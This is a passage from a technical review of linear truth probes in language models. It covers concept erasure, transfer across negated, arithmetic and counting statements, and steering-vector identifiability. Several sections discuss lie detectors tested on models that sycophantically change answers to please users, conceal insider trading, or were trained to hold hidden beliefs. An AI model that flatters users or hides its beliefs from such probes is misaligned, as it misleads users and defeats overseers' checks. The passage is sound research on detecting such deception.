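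One half of the proof starts from a linear score s(x) = θ·x + b. For a convex loss, the average loss over the true texts is at least the loss at their average score, which is θ·μ⁺ + b. The same holds for the false texts and θ·μ⁻ + b. If μ⁺ = μ⁻, the two average scores are equal, so a predictor that outputs that score for every text does at least as well as s.

For the other half, consider logistic regression when it always outputs q, the share of texts that are true. This is the best constant output. With z equal to 1 for true texts and 0 for false ones, the slope of the average loss as θ moves away from zero is

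E[(q − z)x] = −q(1 − q)(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

If the means differ, this slope is not zero. A small step along the difference of means then lowers the loss, so a constant predictor is no longer the best.

Removing the difference of means makes the two classes' means equal, so logistic regression cannot beat a constant prediction on the same data. This is true for any labels, even random ones. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, note that a fully trained logistic regression probe scores at chance "by construction" on the data used for the erasure. On new texts, the means are only approximately equal, so a fall to chance there shows that the difference of means carries over, but not how many features produce it.

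The direction that logistic regression finds usually lacks this property because it is trained to classify well, which doesn't require making other classifiers fail. In the earlier model with two entries, logistic regression found (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves only the sum of the two entries, which is 2 or 0 for true statements and 0 or −2 for false ones, so a new probe can still get three of the four right. Removing the difference of means, (2, 0), leaves only the topic.

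The theorem fixes which direction to erase, but there is more than one way to erase it. Belrose and colleagues choose the method that changes the activations least on average. In their example, the activations have a first entry X₁ and a second entry X₂ = X₁ + Z, where Z is the label. X₁ and Z are independent, and each equals 1 or −1. Setting X₂ to zero erases Z with a mean squared change of 2. Replacing X₂ with X₁ also erases Z, with a mean squared change of 1.

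The choice of erasure method can matter a great deal. Erasing part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA-7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with a newer method, and to 3.24 with an older method that meets the same condition. An experimenter who used only the older method would overestimate how much the model relies on parts of speech.

### A rival feature can survive the removal

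Equal means don't guarantee chance accuracy, because accuracy counts only which side of a threshold each text falls on and so is not a convex loss. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) show in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that a few outliers can pull a mean so far that a linear classifier still works after the removal. They found this to be a minor problem in practice. For gender in word embeddings, one removal achieved what took the repeated method 10 to 15 rounds, although a nonlinear classifier could still recover gender with 81.6 per cent accuracy.

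The exception matters for truth because the outliers could be the statements on which truth and a rival feature disagree. For example, an invented model might represent truth in one entry and common belief in the other, each as 1 or −1, with the two agreeing on 90 per cent of statements. The true statements then have a mean of (1, 0.8) and the false ones (−1, −0.8), so the difference of means is (2, 1.6). Removing this direction leaves only the information in 0.8 times the first entry, minus the second.

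| True | Commonly believed | Share of statements (%) | Activation | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 45 | (1, 1) | −0.2 |
| Yes | No | 5 | (1, −1) | 1.8 |
| No | No | 45 | (−1, −1) | 0.2 |
| No | Yes | 5 | (−1, 1) | −1.8 |

The remaining values average zero for both true and false statements, so logistic regression trained on truth outputs 0.5 for everything. Their sign still identifies common belief perfectly, and a probe that calls negative values true classifies 90 per cent of the statements correctly. The removal makes the supervised truth probe fail but leaves common belief fully readable, so Burns's inference to a single underlying feature does not follow.

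Truth is still readable in this example if common belief is known. Among commonly believed statements, the true ones are at −0.2 and the false ones at −1.8. He and colleagues found something similar in the representations that image models produce from chest X-rays. After they used LEACE to erase information about whether a patient had a chest tube, it was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

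The drop in CCS's accuracy to chance in Roger's experiment is somewhat better evidence for Burns. CCS does not train on truth labels, so it could have found a remainder like the one in the table and kept its accuracy near 90 per cent. The drop is therefore evidence against a prominent rival feature that often disagrees with truth on those datasets. But if common belief matched truth on every text, the two features would have the same difference of means, and removing one would remove the other. They probably match almost everywhere on tasks such as judging film reviews.

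### Five directions in Llama-3.3-70B

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) searched a much wider range of texts in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They combined definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction and ethical judgements with several datasets about lying, including cases where the model had changed its answer to agree with a user and others where it had concealed insider trading. They trained a supervised probe on all the data together, removed its direction from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, and trained another probe on what remained.

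Repeated projection produced five mutually perpendicular directions that were accurate across all the datasets. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85 per cent on logical claims to 100 per cent on insider trading. Ying and colleagues chose to stop at five and move on to directions that work only for some kinds of statement. They knew that repeated projection is a poor way to erase a property, but used it because they wanted several accurate directions. The theorem implies that if they had removed the difference of means instead, logistic regression could not have found another accurate direction on the same data after the first round.

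The breadth of the datasets makes a shared quirk less likely than in Roger's experiment. But the labels do not always indicate whether a statement is factually true. In one dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, and Ying and colleagues count a true statement made under that prompt as a lie. A direction that correctly classifies both this dataset and plain facts must depend partly on the prompt's instructions.

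### Testing whether directions are equivalent

The angle between two directions says little about whether their probes give the same answers. In Ying and colleagues' data, the activations vary appreciably along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. Adding to a probe's direction a vector along which the activations do not vary changes the angle but none of the outputs apart from a constant, which the bias can absorb. They therefore compare directions a and b with a cosine that takes the variation into account:

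aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores, so the expression is the correlation between those scores. It predicts how well a probe trained on one dataset works on another with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. In Mennen's example, two single-entry probes have an ordinary cosine of 0 but a correlation of 0.99.

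A high correlation over a whole dataset is still not enough to establish equivalence, because rival features that usually agree will have one too. Nor is the accuracy of each probe enough. Two probes that score 92 and 91 per cent must agree on at least 83 per cent of the questions, and might agree on as many as 99. The useful measurement is how often they agree on statements where truth and its correlates part. For the invented model with truth and common belief, the results would be:

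| Probes compared | Agreement on all statements (%) | Agreement where truth and common belief differ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two probes for truth | 100 | 100 |
| One for truth, one for common belief | 90 | 0 |

Real probes make mistakes, so even two probes for truth would sometimes disagree. Training one method twice on different samples of the same data would show how much disagreement to expect from noise. The disagreement among Roger's 20 directions, and among the five from Llama, would need to be compared with this baseline on several sets of statements: common misconceptions, claims that only the current speaker would accept, and true sentences that are unlikely to appear in text. The statements would also have to involve facts the model has learned, because otherwise a probe that correctly tracks the model's beliefs could label a misconception as true.

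If the probes kept agreeing on all of these sets, Burns would be right that they are equivalent for getting answers, at least with respect to the correlates tested. If they disagreed, the differences would show which directions track truth and which track something else. All 20 probes could also agree with one another while tracking common belief rather than truth.

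## How truth directions differ between kinds of statement

A probe that works on one kind of statement may fail on another, and the failure can show what the probe was tracking. Researchers therefore train a probe on, say, statements about cities and test it on Spanish vocabulary or arithmetic. If its accuracy stays high, the two kinds of statement share some feature that correlates with truth. Accuracy in these transfer tests ranges from almost perfect to far worse than guessing.

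### Cities, translations and numbers

Marks and Tegmark built their datasets for such tests. Each dataset keeps to one topic and one template: cities and their countries, Spanish words and their English meanings, or pairs of numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. They also varied the grammar by inserting "not", or by joining two statements about cities with "and" or "or". In the "and" dataset, each of the two statements is independently true with probability 1/√2, or about 71 per cent, so the combined statement is true half the time.

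In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction along which the city statements vary most also separates true from false statements in several other datasets. Probes trained on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with more than 95 per cent accuracy, both in this model and in the 70B version. The two datasets share no topic and few words, so a quirk of either one is unlikely to explain this accuracy.

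In other pairs of datasets, true and false statements separated in different directions. In the 13B model, the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite, so a probe that was right about one would be wrong about the other. In the 70B model, the two directions were the same. For statements about cities and their negations, the directions in the 13B model were opposite in the layers before layer 12, roughly at right angles in layer 12, and the same in later layers.

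Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model may also represent how closely two things are associated. Beijing and China are closely associated in both "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China", so association correlates positively with truth in plain statements and negatively in negated ones. If association is much more salient than truth, the directions that separate true from false statements in the two datasets are opposite. If both features are salient, the directions are at an angle. A probe trained on both datasets cannot rely on association. Adding negated city statements to the training data improved transfer, mostly to negated translations. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also improved transfer, although neither kind resembles most of the test statements.

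Their control for merely probable text used passages that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. Probes trained on these passages did worse than chance on statements whose truth is negatively correlated with their probability, including negated cities (r = −0.63) and negated translations. This control does not rule out association, because a probe for the probability of a passage's last token may not detect how closely Beijing and China are related. The better evidence against association is that probes trained on both plain and negated cities work on both plain and negated translations.

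### Why the best classifier may transfer badly

In the invented model with two entries, the direction found by logistic regression can tilt away from the direction in which truth moves the activations. The size of this tilt is easy to calculate and affects how well the direction transfers.

Suppose truth moves the first entry up or down by 1. Topic moves both entries together by a random amount with variance T, and each entry also has independent noise with variance N. A probe with direction (1, −k) adds up the first entry and −k times the second. Truth still moves its score by 1 either way, whatever k is. The unwanted variance in the score is

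(1 − k)²T + (1 + k²)N

which is smallest when

k = T / (T + N)

The best classifier therefore subtracts some of the second entry, even though that entry has nothing to do with truth, because this cancels part of the topic effect. If topic moved only the second entry, at right angles to truth, the best k would be 0 and there would be no tilt. Marks and Tegmark prove more generally that when both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference between the class means.

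With T = 0.9 and N = 0.1, the best k is 0.9, which puts the probe 42 degrees away from the truth direction. Now suppose that in a new dataset, topic moves the two entries in opposite directions instead of together. If all the variation is normally distributed, the accuracies are:

| Probe | Original statements (%) | New statements (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, (1, −0.9) | 99 | 71 |
| Difference of means, (1, 0) | 84 | 84 |

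The tilt cancels the interference in the training data but adds to it in the new data. So a probe can fail to transfer even if truth moves the activations the same way in both datasets.

Real models show a milder version of this. In the larger models that Marks and Tegmark tested, logistic regression and difference-of-means probes transferred about equally well. In later tests on LLaMA3-8B, described below, logistic regression did slightly better on unfamiliar topics (94.6 per cent against 92.2), and difference of means did better by a wider margin on role-played conversations (90.5 per cent against 79).

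### Negated statements

Marks and Tegmark included negations because Levinstein and Herrmann had found that probes fail on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's method, which uses a small neural network with several layers as the probe. They trained it on LLaMA-30B's activations for plain statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics, then tested it on plain and negated statements of scientific facts. They also trained new probes on all the plain datasets, including the scientific facts, plus 550 negated statements about companies.

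| Layer (of 60) | Plain facts (%) | Negated facts (%) | Negated facts, after training on negated companies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |

They concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training set but not in even slightly more general settings. That seems right for these probes, but it doesn't show that LLaMA-30B lacks a general truth feature, because the second round of training did little to steer the probes towards one. The 550 negated statements were only about 3 per cent of the training set, so a probe could classify nearly all of it correctly while ignoring negation. The feature also did not simply reverse under negation. If it had, a probe that classified 82 per cent of plain facts correctly would have classified 18 per cent of the negated ones correctly,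 not 37 to 41 per cent.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, trained linear probes on equal numbers of plain and negated statements from six topics. They approximate each activation as

x ≈ μ + t·g + t·s·h

where μ is the average for the dataset, t is +1 for true and −1 for false, and s is +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector g is a general truth direction, because truth moves every activation the same way along it. The vector h is sensitive to polarity, meaning whether a statement is plain or negated: truth moves plain statements one way along it and negated statements the other way.

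Truth therefore moves plain statements along g + h and negated ones along g − h. To see how well a probe trained only on plain statements should transfer, multiply the two:

(g + h)·(g − h) = |g|² − |h|²

If h is longer than g, the result is negative and the probe labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true. If the two are equally long, the truth directions for plain and negated statements are at right angles, and the probe performs near chance on negated statements. If g is longer, the probe transfers to negated statements. This reproduces the three stages that Marks and Tegmark saw across the layers of LLaMA-2-13B.

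On LLaMA3-8B, Bürger and colleagues found that g ranked true statements above false ones with an AUROC of 0.98 across plain and negated statements. Along h, the AUROC was close to 1 for plain statements and close to 0 for negated ones. An AUROC of 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one. They found similar pairs of directions in models from the Gemma, LLaMA-2 and Mistral families. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, repeated the test on the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to plain statements had an AUROC of 0.98 on other plain statements and 0.08 on negated ones, while the general direction reached 0.95 on the negated ones.

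The formula also suggests why contrast pairs that match a statement with its negation are useful. Subtracting the averages puts one half of the pair at t·g + t·h and the other at −t·g + t·h. The polarity-sensitive part, t·h, is the same in both halves, so they differ only along g. In practice, CCS was less accurate than the supervised probes on new topics, at 84.8 per cent, and varied much more between training runs.

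### Is the truth subspace two-dimensional?

Bürger and colleagues argue that two dimensions capture most of the linear representation of truth. For each dataset, they averaged the activations for true statements and for false statements separately. Two principal components accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variation in these averages, and these components closely matched g and h. Adding statements with "and", statements with "or" and German translations did not produce a prominent third component.

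That leaves up to 40 per cent of the variation unexplained, even after averaging has removed variation unrelated to truth. When Bürger and colleagues projected g and h out of the activations, true and false statements about cities were still linearly separable. A probe trained on the remaining activations for plain and negated city statements failed on other topics, so they infer that some features correlate with truth only within a topic. When they added "and" statements about cities to the training set, the probe worked again on "and" and "or" statements about other topics, which suggests some further shared structure. They conclude only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions.

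Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, dispute that the two dimensions persist across the model's layers. They measured the same two directions in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38 per cent of the truth-related variance and the general one about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues studied, each explained about 33 per cent. By the middle layers, the general direction explained more than the polarity-sensitive one. Accordingly, a probe trained on affirmative city statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10, but transferred well to them in later layers.

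This is strong evidence that studying one layer can mislead, since Bürger and colleagues happened to choose the layer where the two directions were about equal. But it doesn't explain the older failure well, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed three layers near the end of LLaMA-30B, where the general direction should dominate. They also used probes that were more flexible than linear ones and read activations at the last word instead of the full stop. Either choice might explain the discrepancy, but nobody seems to have tested which one does.

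### From simple facts to role-played lies

Bürger and colleagues also built a classifier that uses two numbers, the activation's positions along g and along a polarity direction, because plain and negated statements need slightly different thresholds. They trained it only on simple facts, then ran LLaMA3-8B through 26 role-playing scenarios, each in one version with an incentive to lie and another without. In one scenario, a buyer asks an estate agent about pests, and the agent either has a house with no pests or must sell one with hidden termites.

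The classifier correctly classified 94 per cent of the unambiguous replies (49 lies and 55 honest answers, out of 208 replies), compared with 73 per cent for CCS. These replies are very different from the sentences about cities it was transferred from, but a probe may not need to represent the model's beliefs to classify them. In the termite example, the prompt states that the house has termites and the agent denies it. A probe that only detects whether a sentence contradicts the text before it would classify this lie correctly.

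### More datasets and different tasks

If probes fail because they rely on features peculiar to their training data, more varied data should help. According to Ying and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that probes trained on one dataset lost about 25 per cent of their accuracy on other data, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets generalized well to new tasks. We would expect this from the formula with g and h, because each added kind of statement makes another misleading feature useless, just as negated statements did with association.

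Azizian and colleagues (2025) concluded, more pessimistically, that truth directions for different tasks are almost at right angles. Two points weaken this conclusion. Poulis and colleagues point out that these probes predict whether the model's own output is correct, which may be a different property from the truth of a statement the model reads. The angle between directions also predicts transfer poorly. Ying and colleagues report that the cosine between two of these directions correlated only moderately with how well one probe worked on the other's task (r = 0.59), accounting for about a third of the variation.

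Bao and colleagues (2025) found a consistent truth direction in some models but not others, with clearer results in more capable models, especially for negation. Probes trained on simple statements transferred well to logical combinations of them but, according to Poulis and colleagues, less well to the general-knowledge questions of MMLU and TriviaQA. These harder questions differ from simple statements in several ways, including topic, ambiguity and the amount of reasoning they need, so this result alone does not show why transfer was weaker.

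All of these probes sort statements into true and false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad criticised that choice in *Trilemma of Truth*. They trained classifiers with a third category for statements that are neither, and report a third signal in the activations that differs from the signals for true and false. If they are right, a low score from a two-way probe could mean that the model represents a statement as false or that it does not represent it as either true or false.

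A single direction also fits mixed material badly. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, Vicidomini tested the direction along which true and false versions differ most. It had an AUROC of 0.94, against 0.99 for logistic regression. On a mixture of obscure facts and common misconceptions, the scores were 0.64 and 0.84. Vicidomini interprets the wider gap as a sign that truth occupies more dimensions when the model knows less and the material is more varied. But logistic regression also uses a single direction, so the gap shows that the direction of greatest difference can be a poor classifier, as the calculation with two entries would predict when there is a lot of interference.

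### Layer, difficulty and instructions

Poulis and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty while holding the topic constant. Their easiest task uses statements like "The city of Paris is in France". A harder one uses statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. This requires the same sort of knowledge, but the model has to recall more facts and count. They also wrote equations with one, two or three arithmetic operations.

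Truth became readable in early to middle layers for simple facts and much later for counting and arithmetic. Probes trained on simple facts transferred to negated and combined statements in the later layers, but did much worse on counting. Training on an easier counting task, with two cities instead of five, did not help. That probe had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city task, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city task itself. The model can solve the two-city task by checking the two facts separately, without counting, and truth became readable there in the same early layers as for simple facts.

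For arithmetic, probes trained on equations with one operation did worse on equations with two and worse still on equations with three. Probes trained on two operations stayed below 0.65 on three. If a model has not worked out (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) by the end of the equation, a probe cannot detect there whether the model judges the equation true. Poulis and colleagues did not study the models' answers, so the arithmetic results cannot show whether the models lacked a truth direction or had not done the calculation. The five-city task is better evidence, because a probe trained on it found the answer fairly often. The harder statements were also longer, which may have affected the results.

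Instructions also changed the directions. Poulis and colleagues gave the model either a bare statement or the same statement after the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the probes for the two formats were almost at right angles, and in some layers a probe trained on bare statements did much worse when the question was present. Probes for differently worded questions were closely aligned. Results were similar when both formats ended with the same punctuation mark, so the final token does not explain the change.

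The question also improved transfer between tasks. At layer 25, probes trained on equations with two operations transferred weakly to simple facts without the question, but had an average AUROC of 0.96 with it. Perhaps a model that has been asked to judge correctness represents its verdict in the same form across tasks, in preparation for answering. The shared direction might then represent something like "the answer here is yes", which would be useful for predicting the answer but might be absent when the model is doing something else.

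### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests, using Llama-3.3-70B and the five kinds of truth listed in the last section, including definitions ("A triangle has three sides") and facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). The ethical judgements came from an existing dataset. Another language model wrote the other statements and produced false versions in several ways, such as adding "not", changing a number or swapping a name, and Ying and colleagues checked the results by hand. They averaged the layer 33 activations over all the tokens in each statement and trained logistic regression on the averages.

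Probes trained on any of the five kinds of statement transferred well to the other four. For example, probes trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. However, the same probes scored only about 0.55 on two new datasets about lying.

The sycophancy dataset uses multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. Ying and colleagues first asked each question plainly and took the model's answer as its belief. They then asked again on behalf of a user with impressive credentials who favours one option. If the model switched to the user's choice, they counted the reply as a lie. For comparison, they kept the question and biography but had the user favour the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe cannot do well merely by detecting agreement.

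The label is correct only if the model's belief stayed the same when its answer changed. The view of a user with a doctorate in physics is good evidence about a physics question, so a model might reasonably revise its belief. The model changed its answer on 8.5 per cent of questions, and did so more often when it had been less confident, which is consistent with both sincere revision and flattery. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, or with more than 50 per cent confidence, which makes sincere revision less likely but does not rule it out. If some of the changes were sincere, a probe that detects belief should not flag them.

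The other dataset uses an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements count as lies because they do not comply. The score of 0.55 fits neither a probe that tracks only whether a statement is true, which should score close to 0, nor one that tracks only whether it complies, which should score close to 1.

The formula for negation suggests one way this could happen. Let s be +1 for an ordinary prompt and −1 for the dishonest one. Then g represents whether the statement is true, and h whether it is what the prompt calls for. Probes trained on ordinary facts would find g + h, since the two always agree there. After the dishonest prompt they disagree, so a probe that weighs them equally would score at chance. This can't be the whole explanation, because it predicts that scores will fall on the same side of 0.5 in both directions of transfer, but probes trained on the dishonest prompt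 scored about 0.28 on ordinary facts.

### Recovering a shared direction

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets, it did about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe. The poor transfer between datasets therefore showed only that training on one kind of statement does not single out a shared direction, not that none exists. Bürger and colleagues had found the same on a smaller scale with negation.

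It is less clear what the shared direction represents, though it must depend partly on the prompt's instructions. In the two-part picture, h represents compliance with the prompt, and h alone would classify both the dishonest prompt and ordinary facts correctly. This resembles the suggestion by Lampinen and colleagues that probes track which answer the model treats as correct behaviour. Sycophantic replies are harder to explain this way, because giving users the answer they favour is a form of compliance but is labelled as lying. The joint probe may combine several features that no single description covers.

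Ying and colleagues next looked for directions that only some kinds of truth share. They used LEACE, the erasure method described earlier, to remove the linear information about truth for one kind of statement, then trained new probes on the others. Each probe was still almost perfect on the kind it was trained on. It also transferred to some other kinds but fell to chance on others, depending on what had been erased and on the training data. If all five kinds had relied only on a single shared direction, erasing it for one kind would have made the probes fail on all of them.

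Ying and colleagues estimate how much structure each possible group of datasets shares, using a method that favours as few groups as possible. By this estimate, most of the structure is shared by groups of three to six datasets, rather than common to all datasets or specific to one. The method greatly simplifies by assuming that a probe's performance is the sum of contributions from separate subspaces, so the exact group sizes deserve little weight. The uneven failures after erasure do not depend on this calculation. Directions that work for only one kind of statement could also reflect how a language model writes false sentences about a subject such as fiction, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that generated data may contain such quirks.

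### How surprising is the fit?

The covariance-weighted cosine from the last section is the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data, which makes its almost perfect prediction of transfer (R² = 0.98) less surprising. One of the probes was trained on the same kind of data as the test set and classifies nearly all of the test set correctly, so its scores closely follow the labels. If the scores of a probe trained on other data correlate strongly with these scores, they must also correlate strongly with the labels, so that probe will classify well too.

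The relationship can even be written down in a simple case. If a probe's scores are normally distributed with equal spread for true and false statements, half of the statements are true, and the scores have a correlation r with the labels, then

AUROC = Φ(√2·r / √(1 − r²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A correlation of 0 gives 0.5, 0.1 gives 0.56, 0.5 gives 0.79 and 0.7 gives 0.92. Over most of its range this is close to a straight line, and so is the relationship that Ying and colleagues found. They confirmed it in simulations with several other distributions and say that a theoretical account is still missing.

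The measure is a good way to compare directions, and much better than the ordinary cosine, which was near zero even for pairs of probes that transferred almost perfectly. This affects how to interpret the right angles that Azizian and colleagues and Poulis and colleagues reported, since both used the ordinary cosine. But researchers cannot use the measure to predict how a probe will do on a new kind of lie, because it requires a second probe trained on labelled examples of that lie, and with those labels they could test the first probe directly.

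### What changes after pretraining

Ying and colleagues also compared base models with the chat models made from them by further training. Probes trained on the non-ethical kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues conclude that the further training moves sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood, and suggest this might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

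The comparison shows that the geometry of truth can change after a model has learned its facts. It is weaker as an explanation of sycophancy, because the same training could have caused both the change in geometry and the change in behaviour. The difference also depends on how the probe is trained, and in two Qwen models it appeared only with stronger regularisation. Even in the base models, probes trained on facts detected sycophantic lying poorly, scoring only 0.74.

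### What transfer rules out

When a direction found on one kind of statement also separates true from false statements of another kind, the two kinds share a linearly readable correlate of truth. This rules out any feature that matches truth on only one of them. Transfer between number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary rules out quirks of either template, and transfer to negated statements rules out features that track only whether the words are associated. Testing another kind of statement can rule out more candidates, but only features that don't match truth on that kind.

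Common belief matches truth on almost all the statements in these studies. In the formula of Bürger and colleagues, t records whether a statement is true. If t instead recorded whether most people believe the statement, and the two agreed on every training statement, the formula would give exactly the same general truth direction, g. That direction could then just as well be called a general direction for common belief, and adding German translations or a sixth topic would not change that.

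The model's own belief also agrees with truth and common belief on easy facts, which is why researchers choose them, so a probe that transfers between them could be tracking any of the three. Tests on lies come closer to distinguishing the three, but if the honest answers come from plain prompts and the false ones from prompts that ask for deception, a probe can separate the answers by detecting the prompt. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* removes this cue by comparing right and wrong answers given under the same persona, such as a conspiracy theorist. The study covers 8,916 responses from three models, and many of the eight published probes it tested failed, particularly in this comparison. For *Did you lie?*, Alan Cooney trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and checked those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Activation probes improved with model capability on lies requested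 by a prompt, but they were much less accurate on these models.

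## Which directions change the model's answers

A probe may detect a feature that has no effect on what the model writes. If only one of many truth directions changed the model's answers, that would be a good reason to call it the model's own representation of truth. Researchers test whether a direction affects the answers by altering activations while the model processes a text, either by adding a vector (steering) or by removing the component along a direction (ablation).

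### Making false statements look true

Marks and Tegmark asked LLaMA-2-13B and 70B to label Spanish–English translations as true or false. The prompt gave two labelled examples, then a new translation followed by "This statement is:". They added a vector θ to the activations at the new translation's last word and full stop if the translation was false, and subtracted θ if it was true. They did this in the layers where they had already found that swapping activations affected the model's answer.

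They measured the result by D, the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). For false statements, the normalised indirect effect is

(D after adding θ − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

If D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and adding θ raises the first figure to 0.3, the effect is 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. An effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones. These are some of the effects they found:

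| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Plain and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Plain and negated cities | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
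| Plain and negated cities | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The probes classified the translations about equally well, but difference-of-means directions usually had the largest effect on the model's answers, especially in the 13B model. The directions came from statements about cities or numbers and changed its answers about Spanish words, so they are not specific to one topic.

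Marks and Tegmark scaled each probe's θ so that adding it to the average false statement's activation raised that probe's score to match the average true statement's. In the earlier two-entry model, the difference of means is (2, 0) and the scaled logistic regression vector is (1, −1). Both raise the logistic regression score by 2. If later layers computed the verdict as that probe does, the two vectors would have the same effect. If they used only the first entry, the logistic regression vector would have half the effect of the other. The large gap between the two vectors' effects in the 13B model therefore suggests that its later layers do not use activations the way the logistic regression probe does. This scaling also makes the logistic regression vector the shorter of the two whenever the directions differ, so adding it changes the activations less.

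The last row of the table is a problem for using these effects to identify truth, because a vector can evidently push a model towards answering TRUE without classifying truth well. The direction from unlikely to likely text classifies truth poorly on several datasets, yet in the 13B model it changed verdicts at least as much as the direction from number comparisons, which classifies truth better. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and probability correlate strongly on the translations, but they also list the result as unexplained.

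### Why different vectors can have the same effect

A model converts its activations into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Adding a small vector v to the activation changes the logits by approximately Jv, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each logit changes per unit change in each entry of the activation.

Suppose the activation has three entries and we follow only the logits for TRUE and FALSE. Let J have the rows (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1). Then:

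| Added vector | Change in TRUE logit | Change in FALSE logit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| (0, −1, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (6, 5, 0) | 1 | −1 |

The first two vectors are perpendicular but have identical effects. Their difference, (1, 1, 0), has no effect, so it lies in the null space of J. We can add any multiple of it to a steering vector without changing the result, as in the last row. No experiment that measures only these outputs can determine which vector the model "really" uses.

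If the experimenter records only the verdict, even more vectors are equivalent. Raising the third entry raises both logits equally, so it doesn't change which answer is more probable. When the activation has 5,120 entries, movement along only one direction affects the verdict on a single statement to first order, and movement along the 5,119 directions perpendicular to it does not. Testing more statements leaves fewer equivalent vectors, because J depends on the text, and a vector that doesn't change one verdict may change another.

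Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use this argument to claim that steering vectors are fundamentally non-identifiable. They assume that the model is smooth enough for the linear approximation, that prompts vary enough to reveal different traits, and that steering has at least some effect. They still need a null space common to all prompts. A language model has far more possible tokens than activation entries, so its full Jacobian need not have a null space, but they argue that in practice many directions have almost no effect.

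Venkatesh and Kurapath's evidence for this is indirect. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found that activations from 200 prompts varied appreciably along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But 200 activations, one per prompt, can span at most 200 dimensions in any model. They also measured how activations vary, not how outputs respond to them, and they acknowledge that they have not verified that the two null spaces coincide.

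### Testing for a null space

Venkatesh and Kurapath steered this model and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct towards five traits, including truthfulness. Their steering vector was the difference of means over 50 pairs of prompts. They added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to it and checked whether the generated text scored differently. On truthfulness, the scores differed on average by less than 0.1 standard deviations in both models. This is a weak test if the steering vector is much longer than 1, because the addition then barely changes it.

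The principal components often pointed in very different directions from the steering vectors but gave similar trait scores. Similar scores are informative only if both vectors changed the trait substantially. The reported effect sizes don't show whether both vectors did, because they compare the vectors with each other, not with an unsteered model.

A further test is more revealing, because it used perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vector and measured how far all the logits moved. These are the distances for truthfulness:

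| Model | Adding the steering vector | Then adding a perpendicular vector | Replacing the steering vector with a random one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 113.1 | 118.2 | 165.9 |
| Llama | 206.0 | 121.3 | 226.7 |

A vector in the null space would give a distance near zero in the middle column. In Qwen, the perpendicular vector moved the logits slightly further than the steering vector. The distances in the last column, which Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise, are larger still, but they reflect both the removal of the old vector's effect and the addition of the new one's. If these two changes to the logits are at right angles, Pythagoras's theorem predicts distances of about 163.6 and 239.1, close to those they measured. The comparison is therefore no evidence that the perpendicular vectors had unusually little effect on the logits.

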